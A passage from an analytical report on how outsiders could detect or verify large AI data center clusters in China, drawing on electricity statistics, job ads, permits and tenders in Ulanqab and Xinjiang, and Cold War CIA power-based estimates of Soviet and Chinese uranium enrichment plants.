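| Computing, all of 2026 (forecast) | 9 | 1,030 |
| Ferroalloy smelters, 2024 (estimate) | 23–45 | 2,600–5,200 |
| A 1 GW site at constant full load, one year | 8.8 | 1,000 |

The first two rows follow from the statistics bureau's report of an 85.2 percent rise in the first half of 2026, and imply that consumption was flat throughout 2025 and then almost doubled. This looks odd, because Epoch AI estimates that VNET alone increased its operating IT power from 38 to 221 MW between July and December 2025. The new halls may have stood partly empty for months. The figures may also have different definitions, since the annual total is for the "computing industry" and the half-year figure is for "internet data services". An analyst who combined the two without checking their definitions could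 infer a jump that never happened.

The reports on the boom don't give Ulanqab's total electricity use, but the amount its smelters use is a lower limit. The city made 11.32 million tonnes of ferroalloys, the additives used in steelmaking, in 2024, according to SMM, a metals information company. How much electricity this took is uncertain. SMM's *Power rationing in Inner Mongolia enforced, high-carbon ferrochrome's power consumption surged* reports that a surcharge of 0.1 yuan per kWh adds 400 yuan to the cost of a tonne of silicomanganese, so a tonne takes about 4,000 kWh. SMM's *Fengzhen City's Ferroalloy Enterprises Lead the "Breakthrough Path" Through Technological Innovation* quotes a local smelter whose new furnace saves about 15 percent, or 300 to 400 kWh per tonne, which implies that the smelter previously used only 2,000 to 2,700 kWh per tonne. Some other alloys need much more.

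On these figures, the smelters used roughly five to ten times as much electricity as computing did in 2025. A 10 percent change in their output would shift the average load by 260 to 520 MW. An observer could therefore notice a 200 MW cluster only in a separate figure for data centers, not in the city's total.

Even that separate figure reveals little about any one company. An analyst could try subtracting the known sites and looking for unexplained consumption. In the first half of 2026, VNET's campus, at an estimated 221 MW, would have accounted for about a quarter of the average load of 920 MW. But if this estimate has Epoch AI's usual uncertainty of a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be anywhere from 158 to 309 MW. That range is wide enough to hide a 100 MW cluster, and the other sites would add more uncertainty.

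The city's figure is more useful for checking large claims. If DeepSeek's reported 1 GW site ran at full load, it would nearly double the consumption the city expects in 2026. If the total did not grow, the site would have to be late or largely idle. Growth would be much weaker evidence that the site was running, because VNET and Envision together plan to add more than 1.1 GW of IT power by the end of 2027.

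### National statistics on data services

China's National Energy Administration publishes how much electricity internet data services use nationwide. In July 2026 they used 9.9 billion kWh, up 40.1 percent from a year earlier, according to China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026). That is an average load of 13 GW. In the first half of the year they used 49.4 billion kWh, as Zhitongcaijing (2026) reports, and Ulanqab accounted for about 8 percent of it.

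In China's industrial classification, internet data services cover activities such as cloud computing, cloud storage and large-scale data processing over the internet. A data center owned by a bank or telephone company may be counted under finance or telecommunications instead. The growth rates above imply that internet data services used about 75 billion kWh in 2025, while Xataka's *Where There Were Once Cows and Potatoes, Today There Are Data Centers* gives 170 billion kWh for all Chinese data centers that year. The narrower classification probably explains much of the gap.

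Forecasts differ even more. The research group BloombergNEF expects Chinese data centers to use 329 billion kWh in 2030, while Caixin Global gives 700 billion and the head of the energy administration 800 billion. The difference between the lowest and highest equals what more than fifty 1 GW sites would use in a year.

A new 1 GW cluster would use 0.74 billion kWh in a month like July, or 7.5 percent of the national figure for data services. That figure had grown by 2.8 billion kWh since the previous July, enough for almost four such clusters, so a single one could go unnoticed. It would be less than 0.1 percent of China's total electricity consumption.

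These statistics are also published late. The July figure came out on August 21. The administration releases the January and February figures together, and published them on March 17 in 2026 (Zheng, 2026, *High-tech sectors drive 6.1% growth in power consumption*). News of Ulanqab's first-half consumption came out in mid-August. A delay of three to seven weeks is tolerable for detecting a project that takes a year to build. The greater weakness is that Chinese officials compile the figures and could list a secret cluster under another industry or leave it out.

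### How DeepSeek's plan became public

In April 2026 DeepSeek advertised jobs in Ulanqab. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) describes several senior posts with salaries of up to 30,000 yuan a month. Chen's *China and the US Race for the High Ground in AI Computing* lists a data center delivery manager and a senior operations and maintenance engineer among the posts.

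Outsiders could learn the company and the city from the advertisements, and could guess the project's stage because a delivery manager oversees construction and handover. The advertisements were also useful to people who already followed DeepSeek closely, such as Xu (2026), who had assumed that its data centers were mainly in Hangzhou or Beijing. *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?* treats the advertisement as confirmation of a Bloomberg report about the hiring.

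The planned size became known only at the end of July, when people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that DeepSeek wanted to add 1 GW in Ulanqab. DeepSeek would build its own data center and also lease space from other companies, so the capacity might be spread over several buildings under other companies' names. Some of it would be operating by late 2027 or early 2028. Lenta.ru's *DeepSeek Will Build a Giant Data Center in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that Bloomberg also used an independent database of local government permits, which listed projects by more than a dozen companies in the city.

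In September, Bloomberg's sources added that DeepSeek was preparing a large order of Huawei chips for the site. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says that DeepSeek had not confirmed the plan and that the model and number of chips were unknown.

Many news sites repeated the 1 GW figure, but they all relied on Bloomberg. The location is better established, because DeepSeek named Ulanqab in its job advertisements. Lianhe Zaobao's *89 Data Centers Move Into Ulanqab* also lists DeepSeek among the companies with projects there by the end of June.

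The advertisements appeared about 20 months before the earliest reported start of operations, far sooner than a Chinese builder would have needed to order transformers. But a secret project could easily avoid such advertisements. A computing center creates about 100 jobs for every 6.7 hectares, according to a local estimate, so a state company could staff a secret site by transferring a few hundred employees or letting a contractor hire workers for an unnamed client.

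### Z.AI's missing address

Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, is another Chinese AI company with a project of about 1 GW. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that the project would use only Chinese chips. ServerNews' *DeepSeek Will Build Its Own Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* repeats the size and the choice of chips but gives no location. A later Bloomberg article in The Star lists DeepSeek and Z.AI among the companies building gigawatt data centers "in the area", in a passage about north and northwest China, so Z.AI's site could be in Ulanqab or hundreds of kilometers away.

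Z.AI's location is therefore not publicly known beyond this broad region, and the capacity may not all be at one site. Outsiders know more about its chips than its location, the reverse of DeepSeek's case in April. The chips could be a clue. At Horinger's efficiency, 1 GW of facility power would support about 370,000 H100-equivalents, or some 480,000 Ascend 910C chips, which is more than half of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026. Z.AI would probably use newer models, but an order of that size would be hard to hide from anyone who knew how Huawei divided its production.

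According to BloombergNEF, large data center projects in China now need national approval before construction starts, a rule meant to limit wasteful investment. The Chinese government therefore presumably knows the site's address. An agreement between states could require China to share its list of approvals, which would give inspectors a starting point for both companies.

### What reporters saw on site

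Bloomberg's reporters found cranes across the skyline, lots full of steel rods and aluminum brackets, and crowds of workers buying lunch from food stalls. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, CNN's reporters saw the names of Huawei, Kuaishou and VNET on buildings and watched guards scan workers' faces at the gates. The scans would help keep strangers out, but they are not evidence of a secret project when the building displays its owner's name.

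Residents can add details that images don't show. UA.News' *Ulanqab Signs 109 Computing Center Projects* reports that one farmer told Channel NewsAsia he had given up about 0.7 hectares for development and received more than 200,000 yuan. Villages and land offices have records of payments like this, and the recipients know when construction started.

The most informative visit was by SemiAnalysis, whose researchers went inside a hall and learned its voltage, transformer type and cooling arrangement. They needed Envision's permission to enter. Ulanqab is a showpiece, and HK01 reports that President Xi Jinping toured the high-tech zone's exhibition hall in October 2026. Reporters would have far less access to a classified site, although they might still learn something from the places where its thousands of workers eat.

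Local water use is a weaker clue than the electricity figures. Data companies in Ulanqab used 1.54 million cubic meters of water in 2025, only 0.33 percent of the city's total, because outside air can cool the servers for eight to ten months of the year.

### Could China put a cluster inside a factory?

A government that wanted secrecy could avoid a place like Ulanqab's high-tech zone. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, is associated with the argument that China could gather its chips in an existing factory, such as a steelworks, that already has a large grid connection. This would remove two of the best clues, a new building and a new substation.

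The region has suitable grid connections. SMM's *New Year Investment Promotion "Good Start"! Two Key Projects Successfully Signed* describes a plan for six ferrochrome furnaces of 45,000 kVA each in Shangdu County, Ulanqab, which would together need about 270 MVA. A data center with the same supply could have about 208 MW of IT power, enough for 99,000 H100-equivalents if it used the chips at Horinger, or 250,000 if it used those at Colossus 2.

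The builder could keep the power line, the main transformers and the high-voltage switchgear. The furnace transformers would be useless, because they deliver huge currents at low voltage to the electrodes. The site would instead need about 108 distribution transformers of 2.5 MVA, uninterruptible power supplies and about 2,080 racks. The builder could buy all of this in China, except perhaps the chips, so Patel's argument is a strong one against procurement-based monitoring.

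Cooling equipment is harder to hide. xAI built the first part of Colossus 2 by converting a Memphis warehouse it bought in March 2025. By late August, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* had counted 119 air-cooled chillers on the site, with about 200 MW of capacity. The converted smelter would need 125 to 160 chillers of that size. A smelter already has some cooling equipment, but much of its heat leaves in molten metal, slag and gas, while a data center has to release nearly all its heat through water or air. Ulanqab's climate reduces the need for refrigeration, but not for fans or cooling towers.

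xAI was not hiding its chillers, however, and SemiAnalysis knew which warehouse to examine. A secretive builder could put the fans inside an old furnace hall with open sides, provided that the hot air could escape. An analyst would have to compare old and new images of every large smelter in the country, and some would have new cooling equipment for ordinary reasons.

Converting a ferrochrome plant into a data center would also end most of its truck traffic. With 200 MW of steady power, a ferrochrome plant makes roughly 350,000 to 440,000 tonnes a year and needs at least twice that weight in ore and coke. Together, that is about 3,000 tonnes of freight a day, or 100 truckloads. All the racks for the data center would weigh about as much as one day of that freight. The ore piles would also shrink after the conversion, but the site's electricity use would stay much the same.

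Metal traders might also notice the missing output, which would be 3 to 4 percent of Ulanqab's ferroalloys. They would probably assume that the smelter had closed because of low prices, unless they learned that it was still drawing 200 MW, and only the grid company would have that meter reading. The builder could also keep one of the six furnaces running, which would use a sixth of the power, so that some ore deliveries and smoke continued.

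## Xinjiang: data center plans found in Chinese approvals and tenders

A company in China would normally need permission from several government offices before putting chips in an old smelter, as it would for any data center. The offices or the builders publish many of the application and approval documents. In 2025, reporters used such documents to find a large data center building program in Xinjiang, in China's far northwest, when most of it was still only planned.

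### What Bloomberg found in 2025

In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in China's western deserts. The chips were H100s and H200s, which American export controls kept Nvidia from selling to China at the time.

The reporters combined several kinds of document. Investment approvals showed that local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai had approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024. The companies' investment plans named the chips, and according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, every company involved intended to get H100s and H200s.

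Tenders were better evidence of progress than approvals. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that by June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing services. Bloomberg also used company filings, which can identify a customer. According to The Decoder, Nyocor, a Tianjin energy company, planned to start with 250 servers, or about 2,000 chips, and lease them to Infinigence AI.

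About 70 percent of the planned computing capacity was to go into one compound in Yiwu, a desert county in eastern Xinjiang (not the trading city in Zhejiang with the same English spelling). RCR Wireless suggested a government computing center in Urumqi, more than 500 km away. This kind of mistake is easy to make when a report leaves out the original documents.

Bloomberg confirmed that there was a construction site outside the county town. An employee of one of the largest investors in Yiwu said that DeepSeek and other AI startups had shown interest, and that the investor would spend about 5 billion yuan there in 2025 and 2026.

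Bloomberg could not confirm that anyone had the chips, and none of the documents explained how the companies would get them. Its reporters asked more than ten people, including American investigators and participants in China's black market, and none knew of a network that could gather over 100,000 banned processors. Two former Biden administration officials thought there were about 25,000 such processors in China. Asia Business Daily used "secures" in its headline, but its article reports no evidence that anyone had obtained the chips.

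Nvidia answered that building data centers with smuggled older chips made no business or engineering sense, and that it would not repair such chips. Later research shows that smuggling continued. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) found 374 companies involved in supplying the Chinese military. Smuggled chips at Yiwu are therefore plausible, but 80,000 of them in one compound would be a much larger operation.

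The documents were most useful for finding small projects, which analysts would be unlikely to notice in equipment orders or satellite images. At the earlier rate of 170 MW for 100,000 H100s, the whole program would need about 196 MW, including 137 MW at Yiwu. The average project would have about 2,900 chips and draw 5 MW. Nyocor's first phase would draw 3.4 MW, which two ordinary distribution transformers could supply.

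Companies named banned chips in documents they filed with the government. Local authorities offered free electricity quotas and operating subsidies, which gave companies good reasons to file and also a reason to make their plans sound large.

### What stands at Yiwu now

As in Ulanqab, officials give Yiwu's computing capacity in petaflops (P), usually without stating the numerical precision. Yu Jiangyan of *Xinjiang Daily* reported 7,500 P in use at the end of January 2026, with another 14,500 P being connected. By July, the zone had more than 20,000 P running, according to China Development and Reform's *An "AI Granary" on the Gobi* (2026). The latest figure, 21,500 P, comes from Hualong's *A Leap of 16.2 Milliseconds* (2026), a November 30 report from the Chongqing government's news site.

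| Date | Computing capacity at Yiwu |
|---|---|
| End of January 2026 | 7,500 P running, 14,500 P being connected |
| July 2026 | over 20,000 P running |
| End of November 2026 | 21,500 P running |
| Forecast for the end of 2026 (made in July) | over 40,000 P |
| Full plan | 60,000 P |

Since January, the zone has added almost exactly the capacity that companies were already connecting that month. To meet the July forecast, it would have to nearly double its capacity in December.

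If the officials mean 16-bit calculations, 21,500 P equals about 22,000 H100s, or 27 percent of the chips that Bloomberg's documents implied for Yiwu. If they mean 8-bit calculations, it equals about 11,000. The plans were therefore real, but after two years the companies had built at most about a quarter of what they had proposed.

Public accounts give few details about the chips. Hualong reports that 128 servers with 2,048 Chinese chips began operating in June 2025. Even if each chip were as fast as an H100, they would provide only about a tenth of the current capacity. Neither Hualong nor China Development and Reform names the chips that provide the rest.

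Sources give different start dates for the largest project at Yiwu, a center of more than 10,000 P that China Mobile and Alibaba Cloud are building with Chinese chips. China Development and Reform dates the foundation ceremony to December 2025. Hualong gives September 9, 2026, as the start of work and places "substantive construction" after an award notice in October. Shikuang's *Director Lü Takes Counties Apart, No. 19* (2026) describes a September 5 television broadcast in which the center's servers were already blinking through the night. The broadcast may have shown an older building nearby. An analyst who relied on that account would have counted the 10,000 P center as running before it was built.

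Power is even harder to work out from these figures because sources differ on how much each P uses. The China Development and Reform article gives 35 million kWh a year for 10,000 P, or 0.4 kW per P, but also equates 1 GW with 570,000 to 680,000 P, or 1.5 to 1.75 kW per P. ECNS's *Xinjiang harnesses green energy strengths to build new computing power hub* (2026) gives 2,400 kWh per P per day, or 100 kW per P.

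| Source of the conversion | kW per P | Implied load of 21,500 P |
|---|---|---|
| China Development and Reform, annual electricity | 0.4 | 9 MW |
| China Development and Reform, gigawatt sites | 1.5–1.75 | 32–38 MW |
| ECNS | 100 | 2,150 MW |

The last result is impossible, since it is twice the load of all the computing in Ulanqab. The middle one fits H100s best, because each provides about 1 P at 16 bits and needs 1.7 kW with cooling. The county's electricity use also suggests a small load. Shikuang puts general commercial and industrial use at 188 million kWh in 2025, up 44 percent. That is an average of 21 MW for all businesses in the category combined, although some data centers may pay a different tariff and so not be counted.

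A 220 kV substation named after the computing zone and a 35 kV substation serve the site. At 1.5 to 1.75 kW per P, the full 60,000 P would need 90 to 105 MW, which a 220 kV substation could easily supply. Its size would be consistent with the official plan but would not show how much of the plan companies had completed.

Yiwu county's 2026 budget is another sign that the first rush has passed. It lists 25 million yuan for "data affairs" in 2026, down from about 98 million in 2025, which was a large sum for a county with fewer than 40,000 residents. The category may include ordinary government computing. Staff have also been scarce. Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) cites a local official who said in May that the equipment had arrived before the experts who could run it.

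### C4ADS's search through 420,000 projects

C4ADS made a broader search to find out which companies build and supply the data centers behind China's mass surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. The search, published in May as *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), started with about 420,000 projects that the region's authorities had approved. Some of the approvals came from the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organization that runs cities, farms and companies and is under American and European sanctions.

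Kondi's team selected projects that mentioned data centers, then traced the companies involved and their links to the state and to foreign suppliers. Documents from 2024 and 2025 often required Intel processors or compatibility with Nvidia and AMD products. Others specified equipment from Dell, HP, Cisco and Taiwan's QNAP. All the products in these documents were below the limits of American export controls. Kondi also found a growing preference for Chinese brands such as Huawei and Inspur, and some projects required Chinese products.

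One of the two case studies shows how detailed a small contract can be. In October 2024, a vocational school in Yanqi ordered a surveillance system for 796,900 yuan. The contract documents list ten desktop computers, including their processors and graphics cards, and 15 face-recognition devices that each store 50,000 faces. Some of these devices monitor the dormitories and send an alert with a photograph when a student breaks curfew. The other case study covers China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary, which operates at least four data centers and has contracts with the Corps.

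Kondi warns readers not to infer regional trends from the two cases. The search used the ordinary Chinese word for "data center", but newer AI sites often have names such as "intelligent computing center" or "advanced computing cluster", as the one in Yiwu does. The search would miss any filing that used only the newer terms.

The method depends heavily on builders describing their projects honestly. Even if all 39 of Bloomberg's projects were in Xinjiang, they would be fewer than one in 10,000 of the about 400,000 approvals that C4ADS searched. A computer can find them in minutes if the builder wrote "data center" or "H100", but an analyst would have to read the rest of the approvals to find one described as "warehouse renovation".

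### The paper trail of an ordinary data center

A Chinese data center can generate documents from before construction until after it opens. Different offices hold these documents, and few give both the data center's power and the names of its suppliers.

| Document | Who publishes it | When | Power or ratings | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project filing | Local approval office | Before construction | Sometimes racks or computing capacity, seldom MW | No |
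| Energy-saving review | Provincial or local planning commission | Before construction | Annual electricity use, if the decision is public | Rarely |
| Environmental assessment of the substation | Builder or environment office | Before work on the substation | Normally the number and rating of main transformers | Rarely |
| Construction tender | Owner, on a public trading site | Before building work | Floor area and cost, sometimes power | Contractor, in the award notice |
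| Equipment tender | Owner or contractor | Months before delivery | Usually quantities and ratings | Winner, in the award notice |
| Acceptance | Builder or local authority | After completion | Sometimes the transformers installed | Sometimes |

The project filing is usually the earliest document. A company that builds with its own money must register the project's name, place, size and cost before starting work. Large data centers now also need national approval. Each project gets a code that appears in later documents, so an analyst can link records from different offices.

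The energy-saving review would be the most useful document for estimating a load. Projects that will use at least 5 million kWh a year need one, and a constant load of just 0.57 MW reaches that threshold. An analyst can calculate the average load from the expected annual consumption, without counting fans or guessing how many racks are full. But the commissions don't publish every decision, and the detailed reports behind the decisions normally stay private.

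Environmental rules require an assessment for substations of 110 kV and above because of their electromagnetic fields and noise. Sites that take power at 10 or 35 kV, probably including most of Bloomberg's 39 projects, are exempt from this requirement. The assessments are therefore a good source of information on large clusters only.

Construction tenders give more detail about buildings than about power capacity. In 2026, China Mobile sought a contractor to build two data halls and two power buildings at a site in northern Beijing, with a total floor area of 99,300 square meters. The notice gives an estimated price of 580 million yuan and a schedule of 691 days, but its project overview has no figure in megawatts.

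Award notices name the winning bidder but often not the equipment makers. In July 2026, a computing subsidiary of China Energy Engineering published a ranking of the bidders for a project in Beijing, with each bidder's score and proposed project manager. The contract covers the whole project, from design to construction. Under such a contract, the contractor normally buys the transformers, so the manufacturer may be named only in a later tender by the contractor, or not at all.

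Acceptance papers are the best evidence of what a company has built rather than planned. Since 2017, builders have carried out their own environmental acceptance and had to post the report for at least 20 working days. A report that covers a substation should list the transformers actually installed. At Horinger, a completion filing helped Epoch AI estimate when a building would open.

### A substation in Datong

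One example is the environmental assessment of a 220 kV substation for a data center in Datong, west of Beijing. The builder, Shanxi Zhongyun Zhigu Data Technology, prepared it in July 2026. The substation is for the third phase of the Zhonglian Green Big Data Industrial Base.

The opening page already links the substation to a data center. It names the owner, the base and the town, and gives a cost of 150 million yuan, a footprint of 1,978 square meters and a construction time of six months. It also shows that work had not begun. Because the data center company is building the substation itself, the order for the transformers would not appear in State Grid's tenders.

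The project code begins with 2412, for registration in December 2024, and 140200, the number for Datong. The company therefore registered the project 19 months before it prepared the assessment. Six months of construction were still to come, so an outsider who found the original filing would have had about two years' warning, far more than from a transformer order.

The public version omits the contact details and leaves the coordinates blank. This hides little, since it names the town and anyone can search a map for a large data center there. The base also shares its name with Zhonglian Data, an operator that buys about 600 generator sets a year. If the two are connected, an analyst could compare the substation's rating with the generators the company installs.

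The load depends on the transformers and how many of them are spares. With two to four 250 MVA units, it could be between 250 MW and 1 GW. To narrow this range, the analyst would need the transformer ratings from the body of the assessment, and preferably the energy-saving decision.

### How often plans become buildings

A search of approvals produces a list of intentions, and in Xinjiang most of them are still unfulfilled.

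| Place or group | Planned | Built or under way | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's 39 projects, June 2025 | 39 | at least 7 under construction or with tenders | 18% |
| Yiwu, November 2026 | 60,000 P | 21,500 P running | 36% |
| Tuoli, early 2026 | 75,000 P | 12,500 P running | 17% |

Tuoli, a county near the border with Kazakhstan, is the clearest case because its officials gave the filed and running capacity together. An analyst who treated the filings as finished clusters would have overestimated Tuoli's running capacity sixfold. Yu reports that the officials expected running capacity to reach 30,000 P by the end of 2026, which is 40 percent of what companies had filed. These shares will probably rise because the sites are still growing.

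Announcements without filings are even weaker evidence. In January 2026 the city of Changji signed a framework agreement for a 1.44 GW computing park, about 40 times the likely current load at Yiwu, according to Seetao's *Gobi "Number Peak" Xinjiang Zero Carbon Computing Power Base Landing* (2026). A framework agreement commits the company to very little, and the project would still need most of the documents described above.

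Translation adds further errors. Yu gives the area of the Yiwu zone as 1,400 mu (about 93 hectares). The English version, Deep News' *Xinjiang Industrial Parks Undergo Intelligent Transformation to Foster New Vitality*, mistranslates this as 1,400 acres, which is six times as large. Someone checking the English figure against a satellite image would wrongly conclude that most of the zone was missing.

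### Projects that need not publish

Overstatement makes analysts look for clusters that don't exist. A more serious problem for monitoring is that some real clusters would leave no public records.

A private company that builds a data center with its own money usually does not have to hold tenders, but it would still have to file the project and get the other approvals. State-owned companies generally have to hold a tender for construction contracts above 4 million yuan and equipment contracts above 2 million yuan. The main transformers for a 100 MW site would cost about 4.3 million yuan at China XD's average price, so a state-owned company would have to hold a tender for them.

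A secret government project could avoid all of this public disclosure. The rules on project filings exclude state secrets from the online system. The tendering law exempts projects that involve national security or state secrets, and the environmental assessment law allows officials to withhold secret assessments. The builder would still need approvals, but outsiders would not see them.

An analyst might try to use missing filings as a clue by matching every large data center in satellite images with its filings, then examining any that had none. This could work for a conspicuous new campus with a 220 kV line. But it would produce many false alarms, because ordinary documents go missing too, and it would fail for a cluster in a converted factory that already had papers for its power supply.

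Even so, secrecy depends on officials applying it every time. Costello's study used more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records, some for chips the buyers were not supposed to have. If military units published such purchases, a civilian company working on a secret cluster might make the same mistake. A government that expected foreign inspectors would presumably be more careful.

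### What foreigners can still read

China has made this kind of research harder, though how much harder is difficult to measure. Some government websites refuse connections from abroad. In 2023 the academic database CNKI suspended foreign access to material including dissertations and statistical yearbooks, and the financial data company Wind restricted what foreign customers could see about Chinese companies. Researchers can often get around these barriers with an internet connection or a partner in China, but partners have faced greater risk since China broadened its espionage law in 2023.

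The revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, also covers "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if made public. Officials can now more easily justify withholding an ordinary project file. Bloomberg's 39 approvals date from the last quarter of 2024, so the law had not yet made such documents unavailable.

Officials also remove details from documents, but not always from every version. Two versions of an expressway company's *Environmental Impact Report Form for the G3033 Kuitun–Dushanzi–Kuqa Expressway Power Project* (2025) appeared on the website of Xinjiang's environment department. One has asterisks in place of the coordinates, while the other gives the positions of five substations to a thousandth of an arcsecond, or about 3 cm.

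Documents can also disappear after they attract attention. When researchers used procurement notices to study Xinjiang's internment camps in 2018, officials took some of the notices offline. It is not publicly known whether officials also removed the approvals that Bloomberg used. C4ADS keeps copies of what it has collected and offers the data on request, so deleting the originals would mainly hinder people who started looking later.

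Officials continued to publicize Yiwu after Bloomberg's report, including its capacity, the number of companies and the name of its substation. But while the investment plans from 2024 named Nvidia models, the local accounts from 2026 either mention Chinese chips or name none. Companies may have switched to Chinese chips, or they may have learned not to write down a banned product. Either way, the documents are now less informative about the chips than about the site.

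Other sources also publish some of this information. Chongqing buys computing from Yiwu, and in June 2026 the Chongqing government published a plan for a cluster of 10,000 chips at its base in Xinjiang. Foreign companies also resell project data. World Construction Network (2026) offers a profile of a computing center on 3.6 hectares in Xinxing, a city run by the Construction Corps near Hami, with completion expected in early 2027. To hide a project after its details had been published, officials would have to find and remove records in several cities and in databases outside China.

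## Soviet and Chinese uranium enrichment: earlier estimates from electric power

During the Cold War, American analysts judged hidden Soviet and Chinese uranium enrichment plants partly by their electricity supply. Neither country bought its plants from Western companies, so the analysts had no sales records to work from. Outsiders can check these Cold War estimates against the true figures, which they cannot yet do with their estimates for Horinger or Ulanqab.

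Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion, and most weapons need about 90 percent. The plants of that period used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. Each barrier enriches the gas very little, so the gas has to pass through thousands of them in a chain called a cascade. The compressors run continuously, and nearly all their electricity becomes heat. Like an AI cluster, a diffusion plant is therefore a large, constant load that needs a strong grid connection and plenty of cooling.

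### A photograph of a control room

In August 1958, a CIA engineer named Charles Reeves found a photograph in the Soviet illustrated magazine *Ogonëk* of the Sverdlovsk control room where dispatchers ran the Urals power grid. Reeves had once controlled Boston's electricity from a similar room. *The Decryption of a Picture*, by his colleague Henry Lowenhaupt, describes how Reeves used the photograph to estimate the power supply of three secret sites. Verkh Neyvinsk enriched uranium, Kyshtym made plutonium, and the CIA did not know what the third site, near Nizhnyaya Tura, was for.

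A diagram of the grid covered the control room's wall, with a small board for each power station or substation and lines between them. Censors had cropped the picture and taped over the names and meters, but they had left much of the pattern of connections visible.

Reeves first looked for a station he could recognize. A long board in the lower left corner showed the same arrangement of lines as the Kama hydroelectric station, which he knew from a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications also reported that two 220 kV lines ran from Kama to the South Substation at Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the east. By following these lines across the wall, he could identify several more boards, including the one for the South Urals power station.

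Reeves could then test his reading of the symbols. If the dots along one side of a station's board were generators, the South Urals station had eight and the Mid-Urals station had five, which matched what a British delegation had seen when it visited both in 1957. He also concluded that the diagram covered the whole region, with south on the right, and showed only lines of 110 and 220 kV.

He looked for the atomic sites among large substations that no city needed. He found the one at Verkh Neyvinsk only because another copy of the picture showed a little more of the top of the wall. Officials in Xinjiang made a similar mistake when they censored only one copy of a document.

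Some of the most important lines were still missing from the picture. A Soviet book said that the first 220 kV line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" was 102 miles (164 km) long. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. Photographs from unmanned balloons showed the strips cleared through the forest for power lines, and one of them showed that the 220 kV route bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. The nine-generator power station at Nizhnyaya Tura therefore existed only to supply the two atomic sites.

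Reeves worked this out in about five months from 103 items in Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 from visiting delegations and perhaps 25 local photographs.

### From power lines to megawatts

Reeves correctly concluded that the dots on the substation boards were switches rather than transformers, so he could not estimate each site's power from their number. Instead, he calculated the flow from the output of the power stations and the number of lines between them. All the power that enters a grid has to leave it, and it divides predictably among parallel lines, so an analyst who knows the stations, the lines and the other users can work out how much is left for one site. Verkh Neyvinsk had seven 110 kV lines and three 220 kV lines.

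| Site | Estimate in April 1959 | U-2 photographs in July 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15% | Estimate about 10% too high |
| Kyshtym | 150 MW, plus or minus 30% | Clouds hid the site |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | Up to 100 MW | Substations as expected; the site made and stored nuclear weapons |

The load at Verkh Neyvinsk was therefore probably about 910 MW, well within Reeves's range. His error was smaller than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI allows for its estimates from cooling equipment. The U-2 photographs are a weaker check than a meter reading, because analysts had to infer the power from them too. But they were new evidence and could easily have shown that Reeves had misread the wall.

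CIA economists were meanwhile trying a different method. They estimated the electricity the region generated in a year and subtracted what its cities and ordinary industry used, as an analyst might do with Ulanqab's statistics. CIA managers doubted that either method would ever give reliable figures. Reeves and the economists later spent a year combining their work into a history of the sites' power supply from 1947 to 1957.

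### What the megawatts did not reveal

The CIA wanted the power figures to estimate how much bomb material the plants made. Output is proportional to power for a given design, but the ratio depends on the quality of the barriers and compressors. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* finds that by 1965 American intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for how much power Soviet diffusion plants used. American estimates of production were still very uncertain, because nobody could measure the plants' efficiency from outside. Observers of Horinger have the same problem, because the amount of computing its power can support depends on the chips inside.

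The Soviet Union also changed its enrichment technology without American intelligence noticing. Gas centrifuges separate uranium by spinning it, and modern ones use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that diffusion needs. According to Bukharin, a pilot centrifuge plant opened in 1957 at Novouralsk, the closed city that the CIA called Verkh Neyvinsk. The full industrial plant was running there by 1964. In an estimate that July, American analysts judged significant centrifuge production unlikely, partly because the Soviet diffusion plants were so large. The centrifuges were adding capacity at the site Reeves had measured so well, but they would hardly have increased its power use.

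AI chips are improving more gradually. Scher and Thiergart give a yearly gain of 1.6-fold, and at that rate a fiftyfold improvement would take more than eight years. An analyst who updates the ratio every year would avoid an error as large as the one about centrifuges, unless the builder had chips that outsiders did not know about.

### Lanzhou before the test

Zhang (2017) writes in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* that Moscow agreed in 1956 to supply used diffusion equipment for China's first enrichment plant, and that construction began in 1958 beside the Yellow River near Lanzhou. The Soviet experts left in August 1960, before the plant was complete.

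Chinese industry supplied much of the missing equipment. According to a Chinese official history, which the US Foreign Broadcast Information Service translated as *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), 81 industrial units in 22 cities provided more than 400,000 instruments, devices and components, and another 237 factories gave priority to orders for electrical devices and standard equipment. The American estimates of 1963 and 1964 relied on photographs and did not mention these orders.

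| Date | What American analysts saw or concluded | What was happening at Lanzhou |
|---|---|---|
| September 1959 | Exterior of the main building largely complete, no power supply | Builders finished the building in December and installed the first machines |
| April 1962 | Plant unfinished, no weapon-grade uranium before 1965 | Staff had been treating the first machines for use since December 1961 |
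| June 1963 | Two of a probable 38 transformers in place | The first group of machines had started in April |
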